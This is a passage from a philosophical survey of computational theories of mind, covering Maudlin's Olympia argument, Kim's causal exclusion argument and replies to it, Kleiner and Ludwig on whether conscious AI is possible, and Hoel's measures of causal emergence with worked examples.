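- **Activity.** If two systems go through exactly the same physical activity over a period, they have the same experiences during it.

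The contradiction follows in four steps:

1. Without the metal, Olympia runs the program, so by sufficiency it has a toothache.
2. With the metal, Olympia would do the same thing whatever the troughs contained. It isn't running a nontrivial program, so by necessity it has no toothache.
3. The metal touches nothing, so the physical activity is the same in both cases.
4. By the activity premise, Olympia has a toothache in both cases or in neither.

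Strong AI, as Searle defined it, claims only that running the right program is sufficient for having a mind. A believer could therefore deny that running the program is necessary and say that Olympia has a toothache even with the metal in place. But then a recording can have a toothache, and it becomes hard to see what the program contributed. It would also be hard to deny experiences to Putnam's rock, which goes through a matching series of states.

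Klein notes in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* that Maudlin's argument doesn't depend on the claim that rocks run programs. Maudlin assumes that suitable counterfactual conditions rule this out. Those same conditions make the motionless copies of Klara relevant.

Maudlin argues that the two machines can differ in what they *would* do without differing in their physical activity. He gives the example of a pinball machine. If we remove some pins that the ball never comes near, the ball takes the same path as before, and a physicist would explain the path in the same way. Removing the pins changes what the ball would have done after a different push, but it doesn't change anything that happened. He also imagines the chains slowly rusting. At some moment one becomes too weak to pull out its block, and someone who accepts the first two claims must say that this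 could stop the toothache, although nothing else in Olympia changes.

### Why activity should be what matters

Experiences happen at particular times. Someone can have a toothache at 12:05, and stimulating the right area of the brain can produce a sensation immediately. So Maudlin found it natural to think that an experience depends on what is happening in the brain at the time. Suppose a person's neurons fire in exactly the same way on two occasions, but after the first, someone cuts a connection that plays no part in either. If experience depends on computation, we would have to wonder whether the person was still conscious the second time.

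*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) adds the philosopher Colin Klein's observation that anaesthetics presumably work by stopping mechanisms that would otherwise have been active. This slightly supports the activity premise. A drug that acted only on neurons that were going to stay silent would test the premise much better, but it is hard to see how anyone could make one.

The premise needs a careful definition of activity. In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) imagine recording every neuron in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button. They then replay the recording, forcing each neuron to fire at the same times as before. If she sees green again, she should still see it after they block every connection between her neurons, since the replay already controls all the firing. They could even cut out her visual cortex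 and keep dividing her brain until the neurons were scattered far apart, all still firing on schedule.

Anyone who thinks that firing alone determines experience seems to have to accept that the scattered brain is conscious. The best response is to count what causes what as part of the "activity". During the replay, the neurons no longer make one another fire, so the activity isn't the same. Maudlin said much the same about an earlier thought experiment of this kind by Arnold Zuboff. Maudlin's own argument still works under this definition, because the metal in Olympia doesn't alter any causal interaction.

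### A replay that does nothing

Olympia's arm ignores its input, which makes it a strange example of a computer. In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) raised the problem for an ordinary network. They simulated a network of five neurons, each receiving signals from three of the others, and gave the network two inputs from a light sensor. Green light switched on both inputs, and all five neurons fired. Red or blue light switched on only one input, and only one neuron fired.

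They recorded every neuron's voltage while the network responded to green light, then attached a simulated voltage clamp to each neuron. The clamp compares a neuron's voltage with a target and injects current to correct any difference. With the green recording as the target, even red light produced the green response, because the clamp supplied the missing input. When they showed the network green light, the neurons already matched the recording, so the clamp injected nothing.

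In that last case the neurons caused one another to fire just as they would have done without the clamp, yet no other response was possible any longer. Gidon and colleagues call the clamp a "counterfactual eraser". If an experience depends on a computation, and the computation depends on responses to other inputs, then switching on a device that does nothing to the neurons could change the experience or end it. (The five neurons stand in for whatever network the reader thinks is conscious.)

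The clamp is less idle than Olympia's metal because it constantly measures each neuron, which could count as part of the system's activity. In a living brain it would also have to keep correcting for random noise, so it would rarely be idle. The argument from noise applies less to digital computers, which can repeat a run exactly.

A version using the pinball machine avoids these complications. Suppose we build walls along both sides of the ball's path, so close that the ball almost touches them but never does. The push still sends the ball along the same path, and the ball bounces off the same pins for the same reasons, but it can't go anywhere else.

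### Whether Olympia computes at all

Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, argues that Olympia is not computing, because in a real computation the input actively causes what the machine does. Klara drains a trough because of what it has read, whereas Olympia's arm drains the trough because it hits a rod, and the water in the troughs merely fails to interrupt the arm.

This is a good description of what is odd about Olympia. The machine also seems to fail Chalmers's requirement for separate physical parts, since no single part holds Klara's state throughout. The arm's position represents it at first, and one of the copies might do so later.

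But anyone who accepts Barnes's condition must also accept that a system can satisfy a whole machine table without running the program, because Olympia makes all the transitions in Klara's table. It is also hard to say what makes a cause active. Computers often respond to the absence of a signal, and *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* points out that an artificial neuron carries information even when it doesn't fire.

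The condition also does not remove the puzzle about the clamp. When the light is green, it causes the neurons to fire whether or not the clamp is on. If that is enough for computation, the network still computes with the clamp on, even though it could not have responded differently. A defender of computation can accept this only by giving up the requirement that a system running a program be able to respond correctly to other inputs.

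### Dispositions of the working parts

Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, argues that computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does it. He holds that a system can run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them, so it doesn't need extra machinery that would take over on other inputs.

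A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, and a thing can have one even when something else would stop it from showing. A wine glass in a padded box is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if someone dropped the box. Similarly, the walls beside the pinball don't change the ball, and the clamp doesn't change the neurons' own tendency to respond to their inputs. So on a view like Klein's, the clamped network can go on computing, and its experience needn't change. With or without the copies, Olympia's arm has no tendency to respond to the water, so there is no reason to credit it with Klara's toothache.

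*Conscious Computations* takes a related line, accusing Maudlin of confusing an algorithm with the actual computations. The distinction is sound, but we still need to know what makes something an actual computation if the unused branches of the algorithm don't count. Kanai and Ma propose that an alternative counts only if the part responsible for it is active in producing the system's current state. In their machine with two variables, *x* and *y*, the part that stores *y* is in use at every step, so what would happen if someone changed *y* is relevant. The copies of Klara do nothing, so what they would do is irrelevant. (Kanai and Ma actually describe Olympia's arm as the idle part, but on Maudlin's run it is the part that does the work.)

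However, it is difficult to separate idle parts from working ones. Kanai and Ma treat a part as idle if removing it would leave the present activity unchanged. When both inputs to the exclusive-or network are 1, the NAND unit outputs 0, and removing it would not change what the other two units do. The NAND unit is therefore idle by this test, although the network can't compute exclusive-or without it. One could answer that the AND unit responds to the NAND unit's inactivity, but by that reasoning Olympia's arm also responds to the copies' inactivity, since it keeps moving only because no copy has pulled the chain that would stop it.

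Bartlett (2012), in *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience*, argues that Klein fails to both keep experience dependent on activity and avoid panpsychism, the view that everything has experiences. Panpsychism is a danger because if a system can count as running a program when it handles only a few inputs, a recording might seem to count when it handles one. Klein can say that the recording's parts have the wrong dispositions, but he then needs a principled way to tell which dispositions are right. His reply is still the most promising for someone who wants to keep a computational theory of experience, because it explains why both the metal and the clamp can be harmless.

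### Letting idle parts count

We could instead reject the activity premise and accept that idle parts affect experience, as integrated information theory does. As Gidon and colleagues explain, that theory allows a brain to be highly conscious while all its neurons are silent, provided they could still affect one another. The clamp removes much of this ability, so the theory implies that it would reduce consciousness even while it injected no current. Supporters of the theory can consistently accept this, because they never thought that experience depends only on what a system is doing.

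It is still very hard to believe that idle parts can matter. If rust can end Olympia's toothache, the toothache ends at a moment when nothing happens, and any complaints Olympia was making would continue unchanged.

Maudlin thought that computationalists would also have to give up their argument from replacing neurons with silicon chips, because anyone who accepts that an untouched piece of metal can remove an experience can't assume that such a replacement wouldn't matter. Chalmers's version of the argument is less vulnerable, because his chips match the neurons they replace on every possible input, but it also relies on the intuition that such a small change couldn't make a difference.

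### Giving up sufficiency

Maudlin concluded that running a program isn't sufficient for any kind of mentality. Searle had wanted to prove this too, but Maudlin's argument doesn't depend on an operator's failure to understand something. He allowed that the right computational structure might still be *necessary* for consciousness. If so, he thought, the system's physical activity must support that structure, as it does in a brain but not in Olympia.

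Someone who denies that computation is sufficient for consciousness can still think that computers could be conscious. *From Maps to Metabolism*, published in November 2026, makes this point and discusses what Chrisley and Shardlow call the "missing middle". This is the possibility that consciousness depends on a kind of physical organisation that isn't computational but that nonliving materials could have. The paper presents it as the most plausible route to artificial consciousness. On its view, we may be able to describe some processes that contribute to consciousness as computations, but the description adds nothing to what the processes do.

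Without a computational theory, we no longer know what to look for. Such a theory at least gave an exact answer, a machine table. Gidon and colleagues suggest that experience might depend on "natural" counterfactuals, which come from the brain's composition and structure and which nobody could erase without changing the brain. But what a neuron would do with more input also depends on its composition, and the clamp prevents the neuron from doing it. If the natural counterfactual survives because the neuron hasn't changed, Klein can say that the computational one survives for the same reason.

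### Whether the argument reaches understanding

Understanding Chinese, unlike a toothache, seems to be a standing capacity, and it isn't strange for a capacity to depend on unused parts. Burning the unread books in Block's library leaves the room unable to discuss most subjects, so it destroys much of whatever understanding the room had, even if the current conversation continues. Likewise, the metal removes Olympia's ability to respond to any other arrangement of troughs. Maudlin agreed that his argument might not threaten computational accounts of capacities.

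He thought the problem would return when the capacity was in use. An Olympia whose program solves a problem or holds a conversation would give the same answer in the same way whether the metal was in or out. He found it absurd that the answer would be intelligent and meaningful with the metal out but stupid and meaningless with it in.

Defenders of the capacity can avoid the absurdity by distinguishing having an ability from exercising it. Suppose a chess champion brings to a game a list of moves and her opponent's predicted replies. As long as he makes those replies, she copies her moves from the list without thinking, though she would start thinking at once if he surprised her. She can play chess throughout, but she isn't exercising that ability. If someone had secretly drugged her so that she couldn't start thinking, she would have temporarily lost the ability, but the moves she copied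 would have been no less intelligent.

Olympia is in the same position. Without the metal it may have the capacity to understand, but the arm's answers don't come from that capacity, so hanging the metal between the gears doesn't make those answers any worse. A believer in strong AI can therefore still say that anything with the right program has the capacity to understand, but not that it always acts with understanding while it satisfies the machine table, because that also depends on how it produces its answers.

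This defence works only if understanding doesn't require consciousness. Maudlin recognised a legitimate sense of "understanding" in which it does, and Searle's principle about potential consciousness also implies that it does. If that principle is true, a computational theory that can't account for experience can't account for understanding either.

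## Whether a running program does causal work beyond its hardware

Suppose a machine does run a program, whatever that takes. People often explain what a computer did by naming the program it was running. For example, pressing *x* in the text editor vi deletes a character unless the user has switched to typing mode, while in emacs, another editor, it types an x. So someone may say that a character vanished because the machine was running vi and not emacs. An engineer could explain the same event by tracing voltages through transistors, without mentioning either editor. If the voltages were enough to delete the character, it isn't obvious what the program contributed.

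### Searle's two editors

Searle raised this puzzle in the 1990 address that contained his argument about the wall. He held that a running program has no causal powers beyond those of the material that runs it, so he had to explain why citing the vi program sounds like giving a cause. He answered that if we know a machine's activity follows a pattern, we know that something causes the pattern, and we can predict later stages from earlier ones. If we also know that somebody programmed the machine, we can appeal to what that person intended. He compared this to saying that a book begins with a bit about happy families because it is *Anna Karenina* and not *The Brothers Karamazov*.

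The comparison with a novel doesn't fit very well, because the opening of a novel stays the same whatever the reader does. If we know a machine is running vi, we can predict how it would respond to keys that nobody has pressed yet. The programmer's intentions aren't essential. If a faulty disk had turned emacs into vi, pressing *x* would delete a character even though nobody had meant it to.

Under Searle's exception for people who consciously follow rules, the program does causal work in the Chinese Room because the operator reads the rules and acts on them. Oddly, his account implies that the program would stop being a cause if a machine replaced the operator and moved the same symbols in the same order.

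Searle denied that programs have causal powers mainly because he thought 0s and 1s exist only in an observer's interpretation. Anyone who accepts that a computation exists independently of observers has already rejected that reason. But an argument from Jaegwon Kim leads to much the same conclusion without relying on it.

### The exclusion argument

Kim was arguing against non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend on physical properties but aren't identical with them. Most functionalists hold a view of this kind. The argument works equally well for computational properties, so let *M* be the property of being in some computational state and *M*\* the property of being in a later state that *M* supposedly causes. Yates (2012), in *Functionalism and the Metaphysics of Causal Exclusion*, sets out the steps, which in a slightly simplified form are these:

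1. *M* isn't identical with any physical property.
2. *M* and *M*\* depend on physical properties, *P* and *P*\*. Anything that has *P* must have *M*, and anything that has *P*\* must have *M*\*. (Philosophers call this supervenience.)
3. *M* can cause *M*\* only by causing *P*\*, just as a pill can relieve a headache only by doing something to the brain.
4. If a physical event has a sufficient cause at a certain time, it has a sufficient *physical* cause at that time. So *P*\* has one, presumably *P*.
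5. No event has two sufficient causes at the same time unless it is overdetermined, as when two members of a firing squad both hit the victim.
6. *M* and *P* don't overdetermine *P*\* in that way.
7. So *M* doesn't cause *P*\*, and therefore doesn't cause *M*\* either.

*Causal Inheritance and Second-Order Properties* (Bliss and Fernández, 2008) explains that Kim thought physicalists should keep mental causation and give up the first premise. If *M* is identical to *P*, there is only one cause and nothing for it to compete with. This identity is harder to accept for programs, because machines with very different physical properties can run the same program, such as vi.

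Critics usually attack the fifth and sixth premises. Two bullets from a firing squad travel separately, and either would have killed the victim without the other. But *P* can't occur without *M*, so we can't ask what *P* would have done alone. Some philosophers conclude that *M* and *P* can both be sufficient causes without any suspicious coincidence. Yates notes that Kim had no conclusive argument against this. Kim relied instead on the principle that to be real is to have causal powers, and he inferred that a property can be real and irreducible only if it has powers that nothing else provides. That doesn't follow, because the principle only requires an irreducible property to have some powers, which it may share with something else.

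### Levels and orders

Functionalists usually think of a mental property as a second-order property, the property of having some other property that plays a certain causal role. Dormitivity, for example, is the property of having some property that causes sleep. One pill may have it because of one chemical and a second pill because of another.

Kim held that a second-order property brings no causal powers of its own. According to his *causal inheritance principle*, when a first-order property realises a second-order property on some occasion, the causal powers of that instance of the second-order property are some or all of the realiser's powers. If a pill is dormitive because it contains a sedative, its dormitivity has no causal powers beyond those of the sedative.

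Kim supported this with a comparison that Gozzano quotes in *Second Order Properties*. If Smith or Wang murdered Jones, "the murderer" isn't a third person. Similarly, talking about "some property that causes sleep" doesn't create a property in addition to the sedatives.

Gozzano answers with the property of being a majority. If six of ten voters support a motion, there are 10!/(6! × 4!) = 210 different groups of six that could have passed it. We explain why the motion passed by saying that it had a majority, and listing the 210 groups would explain it less well. This shows that explanations in science and ordinary life need second-order properties. It doesn't refute causal inheritance, because on any given occasion six particular votes still carried the motion.

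Kim accepted that some wholes have causal powers that their parts lack. He distinguished *levels* from *orders*. A property's level depends on which object has it. A person is at one level, her cells are at a lower one, and their molecules are lower still. A property's order depends on how it realises, or is realised by, another property of the same object. A pill's dormitivity and its chemical composition are of different orders but at the same level, since the pill has both.

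New powers can appear at higher levels, but not at higher orders. Kim called a property *micro-based* if having it consists in being made up of certain parts, with certain properties, related in a certain way. In symbols, an object has such a property if it divides completely into non-overlapping parts *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>n</sub> such that *P*<sub>1</sub>(*a*<sub>1</sub>), …, *P*<sub>n</sub>(*a*<sub>n</sub>) and *R*(*a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>n</sub>). Kim accepted that micro-based properties have powers that none of the parts' properties has.

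Computational properties fall on both sides of this distinction. The exclusive-or network has the property of consisting of an OR unit, a NAND unit and an AND unit, each built from certain transistors and wired together in a certain way. That property is micro-based, so Kim could agree that the network has a power that no unit has. But *computing exclusive-or* is a second-order property. A thing has it if it has some internal arrangement that produces the right outputs, and that arrangement could use water valves or people passing tokens. Chalmers's requirement that each component of a computation have its own physical part narrows the possible arrangements but doesn't determine what the parts are made of. So on Kim's view, the network's power to compute exclusive-or is new compared with the powers of its components, but not compared with the powers of the whole circuit.

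The systems reply requires the room to have a power that the operator lacks, and Kim's argument gives no reason to doubt that it could. The argument is a bigger problem for strong AI, which holds that a silicon computer and a room full of paper would both understand Chinese because they run the same program. If Kim is right, whatever each of them can do comes from its own physical arrangement, and the shared program adds no power to either.

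### Whether causal powers drain away

If physical properties of the brain take over the causal work of mental properties, then chemical properties may take over the work of biological ones, and atomic properties the work of chemical ones. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, argues that this would make nonsense of ordinary causal claims. It is hard to believe that only the most basic particles cause anything. It would be worse if there were no most basic particles, because each layer would then lose its powers to the one below and nothing would cause anything.

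Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer using Kim's argument in court. The lawyer says that physics hasn't settled whether matter has a bottom level, and that if Kim's argument is sound and there is no bottom level, cancer never causes death. He concludes that it is an open question whether cancer ever causes death, so the company needn't pay. Block thinks anyone should reject this reasoning, and he blames the exclusion premise, which doesn't allow sufficient causes at different levels to coexist.

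One of Kim's two replies was that the properties in question all belong to the same object, so no powers drain from big things into small ones. Socrates' pain, for example, depends on the neurological, chemical and atomic properties *of Socrates*. Block accepts this, but answers that powers would still drain from one kind of property to another. If Socrates' atomic properties produced all the effects we attribute to his pain, the pain would still have no causal powers of its own.

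Kim also replied that identity stops the drain. If being water is the same property as being made of H<sub>2</sub>O molecules in a certain arrangement, then it can't lose its powers to that arrangement. Block objects that many useful properties aren't identical with any single arrangement. Diamond and glass are both rigid, but their molecules are arranged differently. When either spins, the same law about angular momentum describes the effect of its rigidity. Elsewhere, Kim split such properties in two, which would give one kind of rigidity for diamond and another for glass. Block asks why anyone should split rigidity when one law covers both.

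In a 2003 response, which Yates summarises in a note, Kim argued that his argument applied only to properties that different arrangements can realise. He thought that there would be no such properties far enough down, and that each property there would be identical with a structure at the next level, even if the levels never ended. This would exempt hydrogen atoms from his argument, and perhaps cancer, if it is a specific enough condition. It wouldn't exempt computations, which are a standard example of something that many different arrangements can realise. Even within one computer, a number that a program is using may be in one part of memory now and another a second later.

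### One gate and two voltages

We can test the main replies to Kim on a single logic gate, which lights a lamp when its input is a logical 1. An input from 4.5 to 5 volts counts as a 1, an input from 0 to 0.5 volts counts as a 0, and the input is always in one of these ranges. On one occasion the input is 4.7 volts and the lamp comes on. It would also have come on at 4.9 volts. Did the lamp come on because the input was at 4.7 volts, or because it was a 1?

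The philosopher Stephen Yablo argued in 1992 that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect: it should include everything the effect required and leave out whatever made no difference. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet was enough to make it peck, but it would have pecked at a crimson triangle too, so the triangle's being red is the better candidate for the cause. By this standard, the lamp came on because the input was a 1. Yablo also thought that being scarlet and being red needn't compete as causes, since being scarlet is one way of being red. Being at 4.7 volts is likewise one way of being a 1.

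Christian List and Peter Menzies reach a similar verdict by defining causes as difference-makers. As Yates presents their definition, *F* makes a difference to *G* if *G* occurs in the possible situations with *F* that are most like the actual one, and doesn't occur in the most similar situations without *F*. If the input hadn't been a 1, it would have been a 0 and the lamp would have stayed off. But if the voltage hadn't been exactly 4.7, it would probably have been 4.6 or 4.8, and the lamp would still have come on. So the logical value made a difference to the lamp and the exact voltage didn't. This reverses Kim's argument, because the higher-level cause now excludes the lower-level one.

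This result depends on which effect we consider and which alternatives were possible. If the effect is a voltmeter reading of 4.7 volts, the exact voltage makes the difference. If the power supply can deliver only 4.7 volts or nothing, the lamp would have stayed off had the input not been 4.7 volts, so both properties made a difference and neither excludes the other.

According to James Woodward's *interventionism*, one variable causes another, roughly, if intervening on the first would change the second in some circumstances. Moving the input from 4.7 to 4.9 volts does not affect the lamp, but moving it from 4.7 to 0.2 turns the lamp off, so the voltage and the logical value are both causes of the lamp's state. Critics object that a fair test of the logical value would hold the voltage fixed, which is impossible because changing the logical value requires changing the voltage. Woodward replies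 that it makes no sense to hold fixed what makes the input a 1 or a 0. His reply seems right, but accepting it means accepting that the logical value never acts separately from the voltage.

Sydney Shoemaker and others have defended the *subset view*, on which a realised property has only some of its realiser's powers. An input at 4.7 volts can light the lamp and can also make a voltmeter read 4.7. Being a 1 includes only the first of these powers, so it is a different property from being at 4.7 volts but still has causal power. When the lamp comes on, only one power is exercised, and both properties include it, so there is no overdetermination.

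Baysan (2016), in *An argument for power inheritance*, derives the subset view from two assumptions. The first is that anything with the realising property must also have the realised one, at least given the laws of nature. The second is that a property provides a power if those laws guarantee that everything with the property has that power. In this circuit, anything at 4.7 volts is a 1, and every 1 has the power to light the lamp, so being at 4.7 volts provides that power too. List and Menzies reject such conclusions because they don't regard the exact voltage, or the exact state of a brain, as the proportional cause. Baysan replies that they confuse the question of which property provides a power with the question of which property to cite as the cause. The exact voltage can provide the power to light the lamp even if the logical value is the better one to cite.

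The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini asked Kim by email what he thought of the subset view, and published the answer in *Kim vs. the Subset View of Higher Level Properties*. Kim called the subset view an attempt to solve a real problem by definition. To show that a physical property realises a mental one in this sense, he argued, we would first have to show that the mental property has powers to cause physical events, and whether it has them is what is in dispute. He added that he would count the subset view as a form of reductionism anyway. His first objection has some force for minds, but hardly any for the gate, because an engineer can measure which voltages light the lamp.

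Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, writing around 1990, gave computational properties a more modest role. They imagined a closed flask that cracks when the water in it boils. Particular molecules break the glass, but the temperature of the water more or less ensures that *some* molecules will. They called an explanation that mentions the temperature a *program explanation*, by analogy with a computer program. The program ensures that certain things happen, while the machinery produces them. On their account, the input's being a 1 ensures that some voltage or other will light the lamp, but doesn't itself light it.

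None of these views gives the gate a power that its hardware lacks. On the subset view, the higher-level property can't have one by definition, and Jackson and Pettit don't claim that it does. Yablo, Woodward, and List and Menzies go further by treating the logical value as a real cause, and perhaps a better one than the exact voltage. That is enough to answer Searle's puzzle about the editors. The character vanished because the machine was running vi, even though the program added nothing to the voltages. But picking out the logical value as a cause doesn't give it extra powers, since someone who knew every voltage could predict everything the lamp would do.

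We should also be careful about calling the property that made the difference *computational*, because in this circuit being a 1 is the same as being between 4.5 and 5 volts. That is a physical property, though a less exact one than a specific voltage. We need logical values mainly to describe what this gate has in common with gates that use other voltages, or water. So difference-making gives us a reason to prefer coarse descriptions to fine ones, but within a single machine the coarse description may still be physical.

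Yates thinks that functional properties do have new powers, but that difference-making is the wrong place to look for them. On his view, a property does causal work by *grounding* dispositions, which means making it true that something would behave in certain ways. Functional properties are themselves dispositions of a mechanism's components, and they ground the dispositions of the whole mechanism. The exclusive-or network, for instance, would light a lamp if its inputs differed. It has this disposition because of what its three units would do, and each unit has its own dispositions because of its transistors. The transistors therefore ground the network's behaviour only through the units, so the units' functional properties do causal work of their own. This is an attractive description of how engineers understand circuits, but it probably would not satisfy Kim, because everything the units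 contribute still comes from the transistors and their wiring.

### Chips that allow no interference

Most of the replies to Kim try to show that a higher-level property can be a cause without interfering with the physics. Johannes Kleiner and the physicist Tim Ludwig suggest instead that if consciousness is to matter, a conscious system should behave differently from how it would without consciousness, and that computer chips don't allow this. Manufacturers check a chip's design before they make it, and test the chip afterwards, to ensure that it does exactly what its specification requires. Anything that would make it deviate is designed out or corrected.

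Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious*, turn this into a theorem. They call consciousness *dynamically relevant* if a conscious system's states change over time in a way that differs from what a physical theory alone would predict. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that an AI system is conscious during some run.
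2. Whether an AI system is conscious depends only on its computation, so it would be conscious in any run with the same computation.
3. The chip's designers have made sure that the run physics predicts has the same computation as the actual one. So the system would be conscious in the predicted run too.
4. But if consciousness is dynamically relevant, no conscious run is exactly as physics predicts. This contradicts the third step, so the system isn't conscious.

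Kleiner and Ludwig consider several objections. Tests sometimes miss faults, but faults are mostly random, whereas the effects of consciousness ought to be systematic. If a chip instead followed probabilities, consciousness might influence which of the permitted outcomes occurs, but they doubt that this would be enough, since it could never change the probabilities themselves. They also deny that their result rules out consciousness in deterministic systems generally. The result depends, they say, on engineers having forced the chip to follow a formal scheme that takes no account of consciousness.

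The second step is open to question. Believers in strong AI can accept it, but someone who thinks the chip's material might matter has reason not to. Testing doesn't control everything in a chip. If consciousness raised a gate's input from 4.7 to 4.9 volts, the chip would still pass every test, because the change would never affect an output. The Chinese Room is a clearer example, since a perfectly careful operator never departs from the program but is conscious the whole time. Kleiner and Ludwig's proof could at most show that the *program* doesn't make anything in the room conscious.

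A greater difficulty is whether consciousness is dynamically relevant at all. In the published version, *The case for neurons*, Kleiner and Ludwig (2024) acknowledge that they don't establish this. They support it by arguing that experiments on consciousness rely on people's reports, as when someone presses a button to show that she saw an image. If consciousness made no difference to the button press, we could learn nothing about it from the report, and the science of consciousness might not make sense.

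A physicalist can accept that the button press depends on consciousness, just as the lamp depends on the gate's input. If consciousness is a physical process in the brain, it makes a difference without causing any departure from physics. Kleiner and Ludwig seem to allow for this, since one of their examples of dynamical relevance is a theory on which consciousness is a cognitive function that unconscious systems lack. But if a program performed that function, a chip built to follow the program would carry it out rather than suppress it.

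The 2023 proof excludes this possibility with the claim that dynamical relevance "passes downward". If consciousness makes a system behave differently from what neuroscience predicts, for example, it must also make the system behave differently from what the most basic physics predicts. One of the paper's illustrations suggests otherwise. A heavy box in the boot makes a car handle differently from what a theory that ignores loads predicts, but a complete physics of the car and the box would include the load and predict the handling correctly. Relevance passes downward only if the higher-level theory left nothing out. Without that assumption, the theorem applies only to views on which conscious beings, including people, depart from the predictions of basic physics.

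### Idle descriptions

*From Maps to Metabolism*, the 2026 paper that bases consciousness on metabolism, takes a position close to Searle's. It calls computational descriptions "ontologically idle" and attributes all the causal work to physical processes. The philosopher Ron Chrisley points out that driving a McLaren isn't enough to win a Grand Prix but may still be an essential part of winning one, and he suggests that computation might contribute to consciousness in the same way. The paper replies that the physical car, the driver and the team win the race, and that the label "McLaren" contributes nothing.

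That is true of the label, but Chrisley was talking about the car. If the mechanics had assembled the same parts badly, the team would have lost, so how the parts were put together mattered as well as what they were made of. Likewise, a computational description may identify how a machine's parts affect one another, and changing those interactions would change what the machine does.

The same reasoning would also count against metabolism. The paper allows that something nonliving could in principle have the organisation that consciousness requires, so "metabolic" organisation is also a type that physically different things can share. A critic could argue that it too has no causal powers of its own, because the molecules produce all the effects. The paper tries to avoid this by identifying each instance of consciousness with a particular physical process, but a defender of computation can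 do the same with each run of a program. The run then has whatever causal powers that process has. Both sides could agree that physical processes have the causal powers and still disagree about whether a process produces a mind because of its computational organisation or because of something else about it.

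## Measures of how much a whole causes beyond its parts

According to several of the replies to Kim, a coarse cause, such as a gate's input being a 1, can be better than a fine one, such as the exact voltage. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to measure how much better. Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, instead measures how much a system affects itself as a whole and not just as a collection of parts. Hoel and Tononi worked together on the first version of Hoel's measure, but the two projects treat computers very differently.

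### Effective information

Someone who knew the position and speed of every air particle in a room could predict that the thermostat would read 20°C. But Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, calls those details a poor account of what caused the reading, because many other arrangements of the particles would have produced the same one. The room's temperature is a better account, since at any other temperature the reading would have been different.

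In 2013, Hoel and his co-authors proposed to measure this advantage with a quantity called *effective information*. To calculate it, we put a system into each of its possible states equally often and see which state comes next. The effective information is the number of bits that the next state gives us, on average, about the state we chose:

EI = *H*(*E*) − average of *H*(*E* | *c*)

Here *c* is the state we chose, *E* is the next state, and *H* is uncertainty in bits. *H* is the sum of *p* log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) over the possible outcomes, where *p* is the probability of each outcome. A fair coin has 1 bit of uncertainty, and four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits.

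Take a system with four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, it moves at random to A, B or C. Once in D, it stays there.

1. We set the system to each state a quarter of the time. The next state is then also equally likely to be any of the four, so *H*(*E*) is 2 bits.
2. If we chose A, B or C, three next states are equally likely, which leaves log<sub>2</sub> 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of uncertainty. If we chose D, none is left. The average is 3/4 × 1.585 ≈ 1.19 bits.
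3. The effective information is 2 − 1.19 ≈ 0.81 bits.

If we treat A, B and C as a single state, G, the system always goes from G to G and from D to D. When we set it to G or D with equal probability, we can work out from the next state which one we chose, so the effective information is 1 bit.

The coarse description has about 0.19 bits more effective information than the fine one, a gain Hoel called causal emergence. He compared it to a code protecting a message from noise. Nobody can control which of A, B and C comes next, but that doesn't matter to someone who only needs to know whether the system is in G. In the 2013 theory, the scale with the most effective information was the one that mattered causally, so a coarse level could exclude a fine one, as it can under List and Menzies's definition of causes.

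### Where the extra information comes from

The two calculations used different experiments. In the first, we put the system in A, B or C three-quarters of the time. In the second, we put it in G only half the time. If we keep the original weights, 3/4 for G and 1/4 for D, the effective information of the coarse description is

3/4 × log<sub>2</sub>(4/3) + 1/4 × log<sub>2</sub> 4 ≈ 0.81 bits,

which is exactly what the fine description had. The whole gain came from choosing D more often. We can get the same gain without any grouping by setting the system to D half the time and to A, B and C a sixth of the time each, which raises the fine description's figure to 1 bit as well.

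This holds beyond the example. Once we fix how often to choose each fine-grained state, grouping states can discard information about what we chose and what followed, but it can't add any.

Hoel replies that it would be absurd to use the same weights at every scale. To measure how strongly a light switch controls a bulb, we would have to weight "on" and "off" by facts about the atoms in each, whereas an electrician would just try both positions. This is a good reason to give the two coarse states equal weight, but it doesn't show that the coarse level has causal power that the fine level lacks, because someone working at the fine level can also try D half the time.

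### The revised theory

In the 2025 theory, Hoel replaces effective information with two quantities that, he argues, most measures of causation have in common. The *sufficiency* of a cause is the probability of the effect given the cause. Its *necessity* is 1 minus the probability of the effect when the cause is absent and the system is in another state. He also uses information-theoretic versions of both, which combine to give a score equal to the effective information divided by its maximum, log<sub>2</sub> *n* for a system with *n* states.

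Hoel calculates the score at each step on a path from the finest description to a coarser one. This is the path for the four-state system, with equal weights at every step:

| States | Effective information (bits) | Maximum (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.81 | 2 | 0.41 |
| A-or-B, C, D | 0.92 | 1.58 | 0.58 |
| G, D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each increase counts as the causal contribution of that scale, so the steps here contribute 0.17 and 0.42. No scale excludes the others any longer. Hoel also measures how evenly the contributions are spread along the path and calls this emergent complexity. It is low when a single step accounts for nearly all the gain.

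The new score detects some cases of emergence that the old measure does not. Suppose a system has eight states in two groups of four, and moves at random within whichever group it is in. Its effective information is 1 bit whether or not we group the states, so there is no emergence under the old theory. The new score rises from 1/3 to 1 when we group them.

The revision also partly resolves the objection about weights. If we keep the weights 3/4 and 1/4 in the four-state system, the coarse description scores 0.81 and the fine one 0.41. Both still have 0.81 bits of effective information, and the coarse description scores higher only because we divide by 1 instead of 2. Its more efficient use of states is a real advantage in a description, but it doesn't add any causal influence to the system.

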